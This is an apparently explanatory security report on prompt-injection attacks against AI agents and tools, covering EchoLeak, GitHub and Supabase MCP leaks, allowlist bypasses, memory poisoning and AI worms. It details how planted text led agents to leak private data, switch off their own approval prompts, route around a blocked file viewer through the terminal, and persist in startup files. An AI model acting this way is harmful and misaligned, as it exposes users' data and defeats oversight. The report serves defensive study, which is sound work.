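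Most servers in the census had none of the three ingredients, and nearly all the others had only one. A reviewer who checked them one at a time would approve nearly all of them, and the danger would appear only when a user connected several to the same agent. Applied to the whole census, the path formula gives 487 × 406 × 190, or about 37.6 million possible routes for theft. Nobody installs all those tools together, but there are too many combinations for a marketplace to make its tools safe by inspecting each one.

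Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from popular tools to test whether such paths work. Nine combined randomly paired tools from different servers, and one used three tools from a single Microsoft 365 server. They planted an instruction in a page or message, asked Cursor's agent to read it, and checked whether private data arrived at an address they controlled. They ran each chain ten times.

Nine of the ten chains worked at least once in ten runs, which is a generous standard. Over all 100 runs, the theft succeeded 36 times, and the best chain worked in eight of its ten. The chain that never worked combined web scraping, reading work plans and naming folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it failed because its tools were so unrelated that the model could not easily be led from one to the next. If so, the path count overstates the risk for agents with unrelated tools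 and is more accurate for an office assistant, whose tools are related.

The researchers had turned off approval requests. This is fairly realistic, because figures they cite suggest that over 40% of experienced users let their agents run with full automatic approval.

The choice of model mattered as much as the tools did. In a further test, every attempt targeted the same chain of tools, which fetched a page, read a file and sent an email. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, spread over five applications and three styles of instruction. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 53 of 75 attempts succeeded.

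### When the attacker supplies a tool

*Les Dissonances*, a study by Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, reported that 75% of the tools tested were vulnerable. The attacker in this study gets a malicious tool into the agent's collection, while the attackers discussed so far controlled only content that legitimate tools retrieve.

A model decides which tools to use partly from their written descriptions. An attacker can therefore describe a malicious tool as helping with another tool's work, such as preparing its input or checking its results, so that the model calls it just before or just after the legitimate one. In one demonstration, a tool described as validating financial data raised the stock prices it passed on by 10%. Other malicious tools collected information because the model gave them whatever data was listed as required.

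Li and colleagues automated this with a program called Chord. For each tool under test, Chord wrote malicious companions and ran an agent on suitable tasks, five times for each position. The researchers collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents, and could set up and run 66 of them. A tool counted as vulnerable if an attack succeeded in at least one of the five rounds. The malicious companions got into the workflow of 50 tools (75%), collected data connected with 48 (72%) and corrupted the results of 45 (68%).

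The 75% therefore measures how readily an agent lets a malicious tool join a legitimate one. It doesn't measure the share of tools that are dangerous to install or the chance that a hostile email will succeed. The tests date from when GPT-4o was a standard choice, and the study doesn't show how newer models would respond.

The study suggests a correction to the path count. A third-party tool's description is also untrusted content, because it enters the context window and is written by someone other than the user or the developer. A user who connects a new calendar tool may think of it only as access to private data, but if its author is dishonest, it can also be a source of hidden instructions. Reviewing the description once is not enough, because Li and colleagues showed that a tool can later load a different one from its author's server.

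### Chains inside a single server

A larger survey, *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), looked for tools that become dangerous in sequence. It used a system called SCAN-MCP to analyse the code of 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. For each server, the system builds a graph that links one tool to another if the first could produce something the second uses, such as a file, or could set up a condition the second needs. Language models propose these links and fixed rules discard the implausible ones. The system then searches for routes of up to four tools that lead from untrusted input to a harmful effect.

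SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain of tools. Each report describes a sequence of calls and its predicted effect, which may be untested. Many reports also overlap. When the researchers grouped the chain reports by final tool and type of flaw, they got 6,848 groups.

To check how often the predictions were right, the researchers took a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by programming language and marketplace, and tested every report in an isolated virtual machine. They confirmed 19 of the 20 chain reports and 105 of the 130 reports about single tools. When they ran only the last tool from each confirmed chain, with the same starting conditions and privileges, the harmful effect never occurred, so reviewing that tool alone would have missed all 19 cases. This is the best evidence in these surveys that the harm depended on the combination of tools.

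One confirmed chain involved a widely used server for controlling a web browser. Its tools could open a page, click on it and upload a file. These are all ordinary browsing actions, but in sequence they sent a private file from the user's computer to a page the attacker controlled. The vendor first told Zha and colleagues that this was outside the project's security scope, but about two weeks later it fixed the problem by changing how the server handled uploads.

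Of the 20 chain reports in the sample, 19 (95%) were real flaws, but the sample is so small that the true rate across all 8,422 chain reports could plausibly be nearer 75%. The sample also included no chain reports from servers with 50 or more tools, which produced 31% of the total. The 19 confirmed chains came from nine of the 100 servers, which is a better guide to how common the problem is. This is probably an undercount, because a version of SCAN-MCP with looser filters found eight more real chains in the same sample, along with many false alarms.

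Zha and colleagues also assume an adversary who can invoke the tools through ordinary prompts or a programming interface. Someone who plants text in an email can't invoke them directly and must first get the model to do it. The confirmed chains therefore show what the tools permit once the model follows the planted instructions, but not how often it will follow them.

The SCAN-MCP survey and the census by Zhao and colleagues counted different things, so their results do not contradict each other. SCAN-MCP found thousands of possible chains within single servers, including chains that alter files or run commands without stealing anything. Zhao and colleagues looked only for the capabilities needed for theft and found just two servers with the full trifecta. SCAN-MCP also leaves out chains that span multiple servers, where the census suggests most opportunities for theft arise.

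Confirmed flaws look much rarer in *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026), which traced how data moves through the code of 15,452 servers. The researchers' program found 549 groups of suspicious paths, and manual review confirmed 118 paths in 87 of the servers, or about 0.6%. That rate isn't comparable with nine servers in 100, because the two teams looked for different flaws and used different standards to confirm them. Hou and colleagues also followed data through one tool at a time, so their method would not detect harm that only a combination of tools can cause.

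## How have disclosed attacks carried private data out?

In June 2025, the start-up Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack that could steal company data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker only had to send the victim an email, and the data left through an image in Copilot's answer. Copilot could not send email on its own, so a developer who checked only its sending tools would have missed this route.

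### How EchoLeak worked

Copilot answers a question by searching the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history, then adding whatever seems relevant to the context window. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but anything they email to an employee lands in a mailbox that Copilot searches. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how Aim's researchers got an instruction in this way and private data back out. Four safeguards failed in turn:

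1. A classifier should have kept hostile emails away from the model. Aim's email read like ordinary business instructions to an employee, and the classifier let it through.
2. A filter should have removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answer. It failed to recognise some ways of writing them, and it missed images for the same reason. A user has to click a link, but a browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page. If the image's address contains stolen text, that request delivers the text to whoever runs the server.
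3. The page's content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images, should have blocked the request. But the list included Microsoft's own services, and one that belonged to Teams would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.
4. Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have alerted the user to a strange email. The email told the model not to mention it, and the model complied.

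*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study of the attack, says the user would have seen what looked like a broken image.

Aim's researchers first built a version that needed the user to click a link. A later version loaded an image through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but the user had to have accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The final version used Teams and needed neither step. This made EchoLeak a zero-click attack, meaning the victim did not have to click or approve anything beyond ordinary use.

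The attack still required the user, in ordinary use, to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. The team wrote the email so that questions on various workplace topics would bring it up, but Ravia gives no figure for how often this worked.

The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context window, including the whole conversation, any documents and messages Copilot had fetched, and details it loads at the start, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker could not browse the company's files freely, but did not need to know what was there, because the model could pick out the most sensitive item.

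Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation gets the model to use data from inside it without the user's consent. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to act for it, another case of the confused deputy. He also concludes that a detector that looks for commands to an AI will have trouble with the email, because it could pass for instructions to a person. He considers it a more telling sign when an email from a stranger refers to information that isn't in the email.

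### The fix

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported the history from interviews with Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss and a statement from Microsoft:

- **January 2025:** Aim, whose researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot operates, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft.
- **April:** Microsoft attempted a first fix.
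- **May:** Microsoft found further problems connected with the flaw. The case study by Reddy and Gujral dates the final fix to this month.
- **June 11:** Microsoft published its advisory and Aim its research.

Gruss considered five months very long for a flaw of this kind. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

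Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped the attack before then. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips incoming outside content of the kinds of links and images the attack used. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from accessing outside messages in some contexts. The first change removes a route for data to leave, while the second keeps untrusted content away from Copilot but means users lose some useful answers.

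Nobody has reported a real theft by this method. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had affected no customers, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites a Microsoft advisory that says the same. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed exploitation as "none". Microsoft runs the servers and is better placed than anyone to know, though it did not explain in its statement to Goldman how it checked.

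### Why EchoLeak has two severity scores

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US standards institute, NIST, scored it 7.5 (high). Both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The change history in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) dates NIST's assessment to July 10, a month after Microsoft's.

GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, gives the components of both scores. Microsoft and NIST agreed that an attacker could work remotely, without special conditions, a login or any action by the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality was high. They disagreed on two points:

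- *Scope* records whether a flaw in one component harms something under a different security authority. Microsoft judged that it did, and NIST that it didn't.
- *Integrity* records whether the attacker can alter data. Microsoft rated this harm low, and NIST rated it none.

Ease of attack contributes 3.9 to each score. Impact contributes 3.6 in NIST's version and 4.7 in Microsoft's, and the scoring system multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the scope changes:

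- NIST: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5
- Microsoft: (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 = 9.3

If NIST had changed only its answer on scope, its score would have been 8.6, so scope explains most of the gap. The scope question was designed for software with clear boundaries, so it is hard to apply to Copilot. Copilot reads files with the user's own permissions, which supports NIST's answer, but a weakness in the assistant exposed data that belongs to other programs, which supports Microsoft's. On integrity, NIST has the better case if the question is about stored data, because the attack Ravia describes only discloses information.

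Neither score measures the chance of an attack. GCVE also lists a daily automated estimate of that chance. On November 16, 2026, it gave a 7% probability that someone would observe exploitation within 30 days, which is odd because Microsoft had removed the flaw from its servers 18 months earlier.

### Seven other exits

In several disclosed attacks, including EchoLeak, data left through something other than a tool obviously meant for sending it. The table gives the date each attack, or an account of it, appeared.

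| Product and date | Untrusted content | Private data | Exit | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server, May 2025 | A public issue | Private code repositories | A public pull request | Partial safeguards in August and December 2025 |
| Supabase MCP server, July 2025 | A support ticket | A private database table | A reply in the same ticket | Advice to keep agents off live data |
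| ChatGPT Deep Research (ShadowLeak), September 2025 | An email | A Gmail inbox | A web request from OpenAI's servers | Fixed in August 2025, before disclosure |
| Superhuman, January 2026 | An email | Dozens of other emails | An image request to an approved Google domain | Fixed |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Planted instructions | Files the agent could see | An upload to an approved Anthropic domain | Willison mentions none |
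| Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Planted instructions | Files in OneDrive | A message to the user's own inbox | Willison mentions none |
| Claude's page-fetching tool, July 2026 | A web page | Claude's memories of the user | The sequence of pages visited | Fixed |

These attacks are researchers' demonstrations, several of them by companies that sell protection against such attacks. Researchers publish the attempts that work, so the cases show that private data can get out by these routes, but not how often a real attacker would succeed.

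### Writing where outsiders can read

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that starts with a public issue, such as a bug report, on the software hosting site GitHub. The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. They planted an instruction in an issue in the public repository, connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop through GitHub's MCP server, and asked the agent to look at the open issues.

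The agent, running Claude 4 Opus, read the issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a public pull request to the game's repository. The pull request contained the names of private projects and the fictitious owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

This attack carried data out through a tool for proposing changes to a project, which is ordinary work for a coding agent and not usually a way to send data. The tool leaked data only because strangers could read the proposed change. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many users choose to allow calls permanently.

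According to Invariant, GitHub's server code had no flaw and GitHub could not solve the problem alone. Invariant recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, and it sells software that enforces such rules. The limit would have stopped this theft because the agent had to read from one repository and write to another.

GitHub later added two safeguards but didn't mention Invariant's report in either announcement. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning what agents send to public repositories through its hosted MCP server and blocking calls that contain secrets, such as passwords and access keys. It acknowledged that this would not stop leaks of other data. A salary or a plan to emigrate isn't that kind of secret, so the scan probably wouldn't have blocked Invariant's pull request.

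In December, GitHub (2025) added an optional Lockdown mode, unrelated to OpenAI's feature of that name. In public repositories, it withholds issues, comments and pull requests from the agent if they were written by people without permission to change the code. This is meant to keep an attacker's instructions from reaching the agent, so it can help regardless of how the attack would have sent data out. It also withholds bug reports written by strangers, which are much of the reason for having public issues. At the same time, GitHub began removing invisible text by default, which doesn't stop instructions written in visible text.

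In the Supabase case, a similar attack takes place within a single database. Supabase provides databases for app developers, and its MCP server lets an agent query them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises a demonstration by the security company General Analysis. A developer asks the agent in Cursor to list recent support tickets, one of which contains an instruction planted by an attacker. The agent follows the instruction, reads a private table of access tokens and adds its contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker can read the message because they filed the ticket as a customer.

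Supabase databases can have row-level security, which is rules about which rows each user may see. In the demonstration, the agent connected with a privileged role that was exempt from these rules. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that the MCP server does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledges that the server had higher privileges in this case. Both accounts are right, because the database enforced its rules correctly on everyone except the agent, which was following a customer's instructions.

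Supabase's server also has a read-only mode, which its documentation already recommended. Willison points out that this mode prevents the leak in this demonstration, because the agent can no longer write to the ticket. Supabase still calls prompt injection the main concern in that mode. The agent can still read private rows into its context window, and it may send them out through another tool if the user has connected one.

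Supabase says it wrapped query results in warnings to the model not to follow commands inside them, tested the warnings on weaker models that are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data this way, but in September it advised against ever connecting an agent to live customer data. It also expected people to ignore that advice, since many who build apps alone with AI have no separate test database.

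### Requests from the provider's servers

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that browses many sources to write a report, and users can connect it to their email. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how one crafted email could make Deep Research leak data from a Gmail inbox. The email contained instructions in text too small or too pale for a person to notice. The user only had to ask for research that involved the inbox.

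In EchoLeak, the victim's browser made the first request for the image, so a stricter content security policy could have blocked it, and the company's network monitoring might have recorded it. Deep Research runs in OpenAI's cloud and fetches pages from there, so nothing unusual crossed the victim's network when the agent sent the stolen data out. Only OpenAI could have stopped the data from leaving. Radware concludes that neither the user's computer nor the employer's security software could have detected the theft.

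According to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), the vulnerability was reported to OpenAI on June 18, 2025, and patched in early August. Radware's researchers published their findings on September 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

### Approved domains

Many products restrict where data can be sent with an allowlist, a list of domains that the agent or the user's browser may contact. An allowlist is a stronger defence than a classifier because the software enforces it even if hidden instructions have misled the model. But it works only if an attacker cannot receive data through any domain on the list, which is harder to ensure for large domains because they offer many services.

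Willison's *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* describes an attack on Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an instruction planted in one message made the assistant gather the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, and put them in the address of an image on a Google domain. Superhuman's policy allowed images from that domain, which also hosts Google Forms, a service anyone can use to collect answers. Loading the image submitted the stolen text to the attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

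Two days after that post, Willison described a similar problem in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. By default, Cowork can contact only a short list of domains, including the one developers use to access Anthropic's models. Researchers at the security company PromptArmor got the agent to upload the user's files through that domain to an attacker's Anthropic account. Because the traffic went only to Anthropic, a rule based on domain names allowed it. Blocking the upload would have required checking whose account received the files.

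An allowlist entry can also become dangerous after approval. In September 2025, Noma Security showed that Agentforce, Salesforce's system for business agents, still allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered the domain and received customer data there. Salesforce corrected the list and added a control that stops its agents from producing links to untrusted domains.

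In November 2025, the browser in Google's programming tool Antigravity could by default visit only approved domains, but these included a public service for recording incoming web requests, which an attacker could use to collect stolen data. Google listed data theft through prompt injection among the product's known issues and said it was working on fixes.

### The user's own inbox

In May 2026, Willison reported that Microsoft's agent Copilot Cowork could leak files through messages to the user's own inbox, which it could send without asking for approval. A message could contain an image hosted on the attacker's server. When the user opened the message, the mail program requested the image, and the request carried the stolen data.

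The leaked data could be a link to a file. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a login. An attacker who received such a link could download the whole file, so a very short leak could expose a large file.

Meta's Rule of Two, a popular safeguard, permits an email agent to read untrusted content and hold private data if it writes only to trusted recipients, such as the user. Copilot Cowork sent its message to the user, but data could still escape because displaying the message triggered a second communication that no one had approved. The safeguard therefore also needs to limit what a message can load.

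### The order of the pages

The most restricted route out in these cases was Claude's tool for reading web pages. Since a page's address can contain stolen text, Anthropic did not let Claude make up addresses. It could visit only those that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Willison had admired this design, which blocked the usual method of theft.

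In July 2026, he reported that Ayush Paul had found a way around it using the links. Paul built a website whose pages each had one link per letter, and planted text that gave Claude a plausible reason to spell out the user's name by following them. Claude followed only addresses the site had given it, without writing any of its own, and the server's record of its visits spelled out the name. The site showed the planted text only to Claude, so a person who checked the page would have seen nothing wrong.

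With 26 links on a page, each visit reveals one letter, so a ten-letter name takes ten visits. This method would be slow for a long document such as a contract, but it was fast enough to extract the user's name, home city and employer, which were in Claude's memories of earlier conversations.

Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and paid no reward. It fixed the problem by stopping the tool from following links from pages it has fetched. Its developer documentation had listed such links as permitted since September 2025, with a warning that some risk of data theft remained.

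### Closing one exit at a time

Willison thinks outward communication is generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove. Removing either of the others, private data or outside content, would leave an assistant that can do little for its user. But his own collection suggests that cutting off outward communication is still hard, because a developer has to find every action that causes a request to another computer or leaves a record where an outsider can see it. These include actions by the browser, the mail program or another company's server after the agent has finished.

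Microsoft's Copilot is the best test of how long blocking one route for stolen data works, because researchers returned to the same product a year later. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack by the security company Varonis that again stole data through an image in Copilot's answer. Copilot now neutralised dangerous images, but only after it had finished writing, and the browser requested the image before then. The content security policy allowed the request because it went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's servers then requested the attacker's address, as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

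In SearchLeak, the victim had to click a link to Copilot that contained the attacker's instructions. Copilot received them as if the user had typed them, so the attack was not an indirect prompt injection. The data left by nearly the same route as in EchoLeak, and Bing was already on the list of approved domains that Ravia published with the EchoLeak research in 2025. Microsoft has since fixed SearchLeak too (CVE-2026-42824). Taler advises security teams to review their allowlists for any domain that will fetch an address a visitor supplies.

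## What changes when the agent can write files, run code or remember?

When data leaves through an image or a link, the user's own files stay as they were. If the agent can also write, a planted instruction can change things on the user's side, and the changes outlast the session. Suppose the email assistant gains a tool for saving files and keeps a file of notes that it rereads every morning. An attacker's email could now lead it to do any of the following:

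- *Alter a record*: it changes the delivery date in the saved contract.
- *Change a setting*: it adds the attacker's address to the list of trusted recipients.
- *Leave code for later*: it saves a program in a folder whose contents the computer runs at startup.
- *Leave instructions for later*: it adds a line to its notes, which tomorrow's session will read.

The altered contract is harmful by itself. The other three changes have no effect until another program or a later session acts on them, and by then the user may have deleted the malicious email.

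An agent can also expose data without sending it anywhere, by changing a setting. Rehberger describes a ChatGPT plugin called Chat with Code, which could change permissions on GitHub. When a user opened a hostile web page through ChatGPT, text on the page got ChatGPT to make the user's private repositories public. OpenAI removed the plugin.

### How one tool can undo the check on another

Developers usually check each tool call on its own. A coding agent might have one tool that writes files only inside the project's folder and another that runs only approved commands, including the one that runs the project's tests. But tests are themselves programs in that folder, so the agent can run any code it likes by writing it into a test and then running the tests. Both calls pass their checks because the file is in the right folder and the command is on the list.

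Taint tracking could catch this by treating the rewritten test as untrusted code. A check that examines each call separately misses it, and would also miss the chains of calls in the SCAN-MCP survey.

A program outside the agent may run a file the agent wrote. For example, it could be an editor that starts certain tasks whenever someone opens the folder, or software on the computer of a colleague who downloads the project a week later.

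### GitHub Copilot: approvals the agent could switch off

In the editor Visual Studio Code, the coding agent GitHub Copilot normally needed the user's approval to run a command. It did not need approval to write a file in the project's folder, and it saved its changes to disk at once. One file in that folder could hold settings for the editor, including an experimental one that turned off every confirmation. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on Rehberger's blog, explains how an attacker could exploit this flaw, CVE-2025-53773:

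1. A developer asks Copilot about a project in which someone has planted an instruction, for example in a code file.
2. Copilot follows the instruction and changes the settings file.
3. The new setting takes effect immediately, and the confirmations stop.
4. Copilot runs a command on the developer's computer.

In the demonstration, the command opened the calculator, a traditional way to show that an attacker can run programs on a machine. Rehberger also got Copilot to download malware that connected the computer to a remote server and ran commands from it. A version of the attack with invisible instructions worked several times but was unreliable, and models often refused to follow the instructions.

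The approval step worked as designed, but it failed to protect the user because the agent could write to the file that controlled that step. Rehberger says this design flaw is not unusual, and he found other files in the project folder that could lead to the same result. Developers often use several agents on one project, so one agent could also rewrite another's settings.

Rehberger reported the flaw on June 29, 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix in August. GCVE lists versions of Visual Studio 2022 from 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12 as affected. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the official record, gives Microsoft's severity score as 7.8 out of 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a higher score, 9.3, although control of a computer is worse than a leak. According to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025), Microsoft rated the possible loss of confidentiality,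 integrity and availability as high, but counted the attack as local and dependent on some action by the victim, which lowers the score. Researchers had demonstrated the attack, but at the time of the fix Microsoft had recorded no exploitation and considered exploitation less likely.

### Google Antigravity: a blocked file that another tool could open

In Google's coding tool Antigravity, a check on reading files failed. Programmers often keep passwords and access keys in a file, which they leave out of the shared copy of a project by adding its name to a list. By default, Antigravity's file viewer would not open files on that list.

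PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a test in which a user asked the agent to follow an online guide to connecting a payments product. The guide contained an instruction, in one-point type, to collect code and access keys. The agent tried to open the file containing the keys in the file viewer, which blocked it. It then printed the file's contents with a terminal command, which the block did not cover. The agent sent the keys out through a site on the browser's approved list.

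Willison's entry of November 25, 2025 quotes the model's reasoning log, which includes the inference that a terminal command might work where the viewer had failed. The attacker didn't need to know about the rule. Trying another method when a tool fails is useful in ordinary work, but it weakens any restriction on a single tool. This restriction would have held if it had applied to the file itself, for instance through operating-system permissions that bind every program the agent runs.

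PromptArmor had accepted Antigravity's recommended settings, which let the agent decide when a person should review its commands. It had also turned on the browser tools, but it found three other ways to steal data without them. It did not report the problem to Google privately because Google already warned new users about data theft. Google's list of known issues also covered code execution through prompt injection as well as data theft. Neither PromptArmor nor Willison reports a real victim. Willison advises giving coding agents keys only to test accounts with strict spending limits.

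### Instructions that come back

Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that an agent they had built would save hostile instructions and obey them after a reset. In 2024, Rehberger showed the same problem in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had just given a long-term memory. The software adds entries from this memory to later conversations. ChatGPT could save an entry without asking the user, so instructions hidden in a web page, document or image could make it save one.

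Some of the planted entries were false facts about the user, and one made ChatGPT refuse to answer further questions. The most serious made ChatGPT send every later conversation to an outside server. This worked because the new Mac application lacked OpenAI's protection against leaks through images. Rehberger later extended the attack so that ChatGPT kept fetching new instructions from a server. The victim had to encounter the hostile content only once.

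An attack through memory works only if the agent saves the text and a later session retrieves it and acts on it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews several studies that measured these steps. In one, researchers planted false memories through documents, web pages and code, and the most susceptible model saved them up to 99.8% of the time. In tests where a later session had retrieved the memory, agents took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases. Multiplying these figures would overstate the danger, because the first is one model's worst result and the second excludes cases where the memory wasn't retrieved.

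A planted memory doesn't have to look like an instruction. According to Matsuoka, a 2026 study called MemMorph changed which tools the agent chose in up to 85.9% of tests by planting three records disguised as technical facts, incident reports or company policies.

Matsuoka also cites a 2026 study that identified four ways for text to enter memory:

- The agent saves it explicitly.
- The developer's standing instructions tell the agent to save things of that kind.
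- The software condenses a long conversation into a summary.
- The agent turns a finished task into a procedure for next time.

The conversation summary is the easiest to overlook, because nobody decides to save anything. If the conversation included a hostile web page, the page's instruction may remain in the summary with no sign of where it came from. Agents that saved and retrieved memories most readily were the easiest to exploit, and ordinary defences against prompt injection only partly addressed the problem.

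These memory attacks took place in experiments, but criminals have also used agents' saved settings. Matsuoka reports that in May 2026, malware called Mini Shai-Hulud got into about 323 packages on npm, a public library of code. It changed the settings of coding agents so that it would run again at the start of each session. The malware made this change with ordinary code, without hijacking a model, but as with the memory attacks, clearing the agent's conversation would not remove it.

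### From one agent to the next

An agent that writes messages can also copy the attacker's instruction into them. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a demonstration called Morris II, after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. A worm normally consists of code that copies itself from computer to computer. Morris II is a piece of text in an email. It gets an assistant to reproduce the text in the next email it writes, along with private information from the user's other mail. (A later version of the paper, *Here Comes the AI Worm*, calls it RAGworm.)

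To avoid releasing the worm, the researchers tested it on an email program of their own. The program stored incoming mail and, whenever the user wrote something, gave the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the stored messages most similar to that text. The researchers set up mailboxes for 20 employees of the energy company Enron, whose emails are a standard research collection, and put the hostile message in each mailbox.

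When the program retrieved 20 messages at a time, about one in five replies and expanded drafts carried both the worm and private data to the next person. Emails written from only a subject line did so less often, because the search found the worm less often. But each mailbox held only about 100 messages, so the model read about a fifth of the user's mail each time. In a mailbox of thousands, the search would have far more messages to choose from, so the worm would probably spread more slowly.

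The researchers also tested whether the text would degrade as it passed along a chain of 20 users, assuming that the search always found the text. Copying and theft both succeeded more than 90% of the time until the 11th user. By the 20th, the rate had dropped to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model had to read. Results also varied by model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet staying near 100% throughout and Gemini 1.5 Pro falling to 64%.

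Morris II could not control who received the emails, so the private data went to the victims' own correspondents. This would embarrass the victims but give the attacker nothing. Some of the data was also wrong. When the worm collected email addresses from ten messages, about a quarter of the addresses it returned were not in those messages. The stolen data was visible in the draft, so a user who read the draft before sending it could stop the worm.

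Cohen and colleagues proposed a detector, the Virtual Donkey, that looks for signs of the worm copying itself. It measures how much the outgoing text overlaps with each email the model has just read and warns the user if the overlap is suspicious. In the main test it caught every worm and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless emails. At that rate, someone who writes 30 emails a day with the assistant would see a false alarm about every other day. The detector did nearly as well on worms with unfamiliar wording, but less well on a different collection of emails. The researchers did not test it against attackers who adapt to it and acknowledge that it may be vulnerable to them.

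*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) showed that the attack also works on Falcon3, a model released in December 2024. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) credits Lee and Tiwari with the related concept of "prompt infection", in which hostile instructions pass between agents that work together. The largest advance was *AgentWorm* (2026), in which researchers attacked unmodified OpenClaw agents on an isolated network. Morris II stays in a mailbox until a search finds it, but AgentWorm gets the agent to write the instruction into its own startup file, which the agent reads at the start of every new session.

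Matsuoka reports that the full AgentWorm attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, and that the instruction survived five restarts in all 90 persistence tests. Even when a filter blocked the harmful command, the agent could still pass the instruction to another agent with more permissions. Running the agent in a temporary sandbox, so that it could not write to its startup file, stopped the whole attack chain.

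Whether a worm dies out depends on how many other agents each infected agent infects before someone cleans it up. Matsuoka gives an invented example with two groups of agents, one well connected and one more isolated:

| One infected agent in this group | infects this many connected agents | and this many isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Within each group, an infected agent infects fewer than one other, so either group would recover alone, but the two together don't. Infections within the connected group turn one case into 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4. Those four infect 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents, which become 1.6 / (1 − 0.45) = 2.9 through infections within their own group. These then infect 2.9 × 0.55 = 1.6 connected agents, so every round trip multiplies the outbreak by 1.6. In Matsuoka's version with tighter controls, the four numbers fall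 to 0.35, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, and each round trip multiplies the outbreak by about 0.01. Nobody has measured these numbers for real agents, but the example shows why a company can't judge the risk by assessing each type of agent separately.

Morris II and AgentWorm are laboratory demonstrations, and Matsuoka's review of public evidence to August 5, 2026 cites no outbreak of either kind. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different sort of worm, which is itself an AI agent. It breaks into computers through software flaws, so it doesn't need an assistant to read planted text. It too ran only on a contained network.

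### Windows, boilers and lights

A hijacked assistant can operate the household devices a user has connected to it. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested this on Google's Gemini-based assistants, using only their own accounts and homes. They sent calendar invitations with instructions in the title, which the assistant read when the user asked about upcoming events. When the user then gave an ordinary reply, such as "thanks", the assistant opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. Other invitations made it delete appointments, reveal the phone's location or stream video of the user through Zoom.

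Google had tried to prevent one part of the assistant from misusing another. A central model, the orchestrator, took the user's request and called specialised agents for the calendar, the home and so on. These agents could not call one another, and each had a private context window. But the calendar agent had to report the events it found, so its report carried the planted text to the orchestrator, which could call the home agent.

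An invitation also stays in the calendar. *The Promptware Kill Chain* points out that the instruction hidden in it can come back whenever the user asks about events, although the software may not retrieve it every time. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, provided the victim's calendar accepted invitations from strangers.

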